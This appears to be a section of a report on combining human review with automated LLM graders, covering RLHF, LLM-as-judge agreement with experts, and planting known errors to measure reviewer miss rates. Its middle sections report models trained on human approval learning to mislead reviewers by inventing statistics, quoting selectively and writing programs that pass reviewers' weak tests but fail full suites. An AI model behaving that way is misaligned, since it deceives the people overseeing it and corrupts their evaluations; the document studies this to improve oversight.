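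On some tasks, even a close reading gives people no advantage. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor LLMs could distinguish AI-written fake product reviews from real ones. A reviewer who guesses on such a task will flag half of the fakes that the grader passed but will also flag genuine reviews, so counting only the fakes caught makes the reviewer's work look useful.

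### Models trained on human approval

A model trained on scores from biased graders may learn to exploit the bias. Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict human verdicts and another model learns to get high scores from it. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs.

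People then judged 250 answers or programs from before the training and 250 from after it. For the questions, 35 reviewers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
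| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the share of correct outputs barely changed. If an automated grader wrongly passed 10% of programs and reviewers missed errors at these rates, both would wrongly approve about 3% of programs before the training and almost 5% after it. Reduced effort does not explain the difference, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

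The trained model had learned to argue more consistently and invent better evidence. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing, citing statistics the model had made up. On these questions, reviewers also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence, so asking how sure they were would not have exposed the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the original paper's training setup. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

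A repeat of the training with the general reward model used the full stories this time, along with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With the other changes but without the story text, the model learned little beyond guessing.

This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF made the models misleading, at least in the setting Chandna and colleagues tested. They did not repeat the human study, retrain the programming model or dispute that optimising for approval can reward deception. Their result suggests that a model will learn to give right answers if the grader can recognise them. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often. The original result about ordinary RLHF is still relevant where neither the grader nor the reviewer can check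 the answer, which is common on difficult tasks.

### Where experts and judges differ

Human review adds most where people and automated graders make different mistakes. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 413 business tasks that 47 experts wrote from their own experience. Two experts graded each of the six models' answers, which took about five hours per task. They scored the answers from 1 to 5, checked them against a list of requirements and ranked them. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did the same.

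The judge did very well on the usual test, which is whether it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. It ranked a pair of models in the same order as an expert about 74% of the time, while two experts agreed about 67% of the time. (These percentages come from the study's rank correlations, 0.47 and 0.34, ignoring ties.) But the judge exaggerated the differences between models.

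| Model | Experts' average score | Judge's average score | Judge's score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 4.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 3.93 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 3.53 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.40 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |

The gap between the best and worst models was 1.10 points according to the experts and 1.82 according to the judge. Yet both averaged 3.65 across the six models, so an audit that pooled all the models would find almost no average error. The developer therefore has to compare human and automated scores separately for each model.

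The last column, which is not from the study, shows each score with its distance from the average reduced by 40%. This brings all six scores within 0.11 points of the experts' figures. Because the 40% comes from the same six models, the adjustment might not work as well on new ones, but the result suggests that a modest number of human grades could remove much of the exaggeration.

Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's wider spread of scores made its agreement with experts look better than it was. But rank correlation depends only on order, so stretching the scores would not raise it. A more likely explanation is that the judge ranked the models more consistently from task to task than any single expert did. The experts may also have avoided the ends of the scale, which would account for part of the difference in spread. The comparison cannot show whether they did, because it uses their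 scores as the standard.

### The case against human labels

Human labels are a doubtful standard if people contradict themselves and each other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* therefore proposes testing LLM judges on the consistency of their verdicts, without human labels. The study applied the same test to 20 graduate-level annotators, using 50 questions with six answers each. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers, so they were close in quality.

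Human verdicts changed with the order of the answers on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, changed its verdict on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. GPT-5-Chat changed its verdict about as often as people did on the easy pairs and more often on the hard ones, at 43.6%.

The study also counted how many verdicts would have to change for all the verdicts on a question to fit a single ranking. On the hard questions, this was 6.5 of 30 verdicts for humans and 4.1 for Gemini. If each set of answers has one true ranking, at least 22% of the human verdicts must have been wrong.

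However, the study gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could remember an earlier answer. Two people may disagree because they weigh brevity and detail differently, even if each is consistent. The human figures therefore include ordinary differences of opinion, while each model's answers were compared only with its own.

Consistency is also a weak substitute for correctness. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, even when the longer answer was worse. The study reports that less consistent judges made more errors, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 on two benchmarks. But one of those benchmarks, LLMBar, relies on human labels, so the evidence for doing without human reviewers still depends on human judgment.

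The quality of human labels depends on how people produce them. The reviewers in the RLHF study who accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers had three minutes and a story of about 5,000 tokens to read. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the same questions.

In EuroExec, experts agreed more closely when they had specific requirements to check. The correlation between two experts was 0.29 for general scores and 0.52 for the share of requirements met. Averages were more stable than individual grades, and the ten harshest experts ranked the models in broadly the same order as the ten most lenient. But neither averaging nor testing for consistency removes a bias that all the experts share.

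### Checks that do not rest on impressions

To find errors they share with automated graders, reviewers need evidence that does not depend on how good an answer looks. Running a program can provide this, but reviewers' own tests may be too easy. In the RLHF study, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the reviewers' tests but only 26.8% of the full suite. The program from before the training, which reviewers had rejected, passed 58.3%.

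Reviewers should therefore run a fixed set of tests that includes difficult inputs, preferably written by someone who has not seen the program. A second person still has to check the tests against the instructions, because the benchmark audits found many faulty tests.

Access to sources helps only if reviewers use it. Wen and colleagues found that selective quotations misled people even when they had the original story in front of them. A reviewer could instead take the claims one at a time, open each cited source and record whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. *Search Arena* used the same three categories to show that users' votes hardly distinguished supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

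Domain experts can find errors that no test or source check covers, but they need time and specific questions. The Polish committee formed a wrong first impression but reached the right judgment through detailed marking. EuroExec's experts took nearly an hour per answer, so developers have to reserve such review for a sample or the highest-stakes cases.

None of these checks shows how many errors reviewers still miss. Developers can measure this by inserting a known fault into otherwise good outputs and mixing these outputs with ordinary cases. If they run the faulty outputs through the automated grader first, they can also see whether reviewers and the grader miss the same ones. The table gives an invented example.

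| | Errors the grader caught | Errors the grader passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer missed | 6 (10%) | 20 (50%) | 26 (26%) |

The reviewer missed 26% of the errors overall, but missed 20 of the 40 that the grader had passed. At the overall rate, the reviewer would have missed only about 10 of those 40. The miss rate to use in the formula for remaining errors is therefore 50%, although with only 40 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%.

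Developers can also plant errors to isolate a single bias. Following the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, they could prepare two versions of each faulty output, one plain and one with more lists or jargon, and give them to different reviewers. If reviewers miss more errors in the second version, the presentation is misleading them. Giving both versions to the automated grader would show whether it has the same weakness.

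Invented errors may be easier to find than real ones. Wen and colleagues tried a method that detects faulty programs from a model's internal activity. It had achieved a near-perfect AUROC of 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on the programs that had misled the reviewers. Developers should therefore also plant real outputs that the grader passed but a full test suite or an expert later proved wrong.
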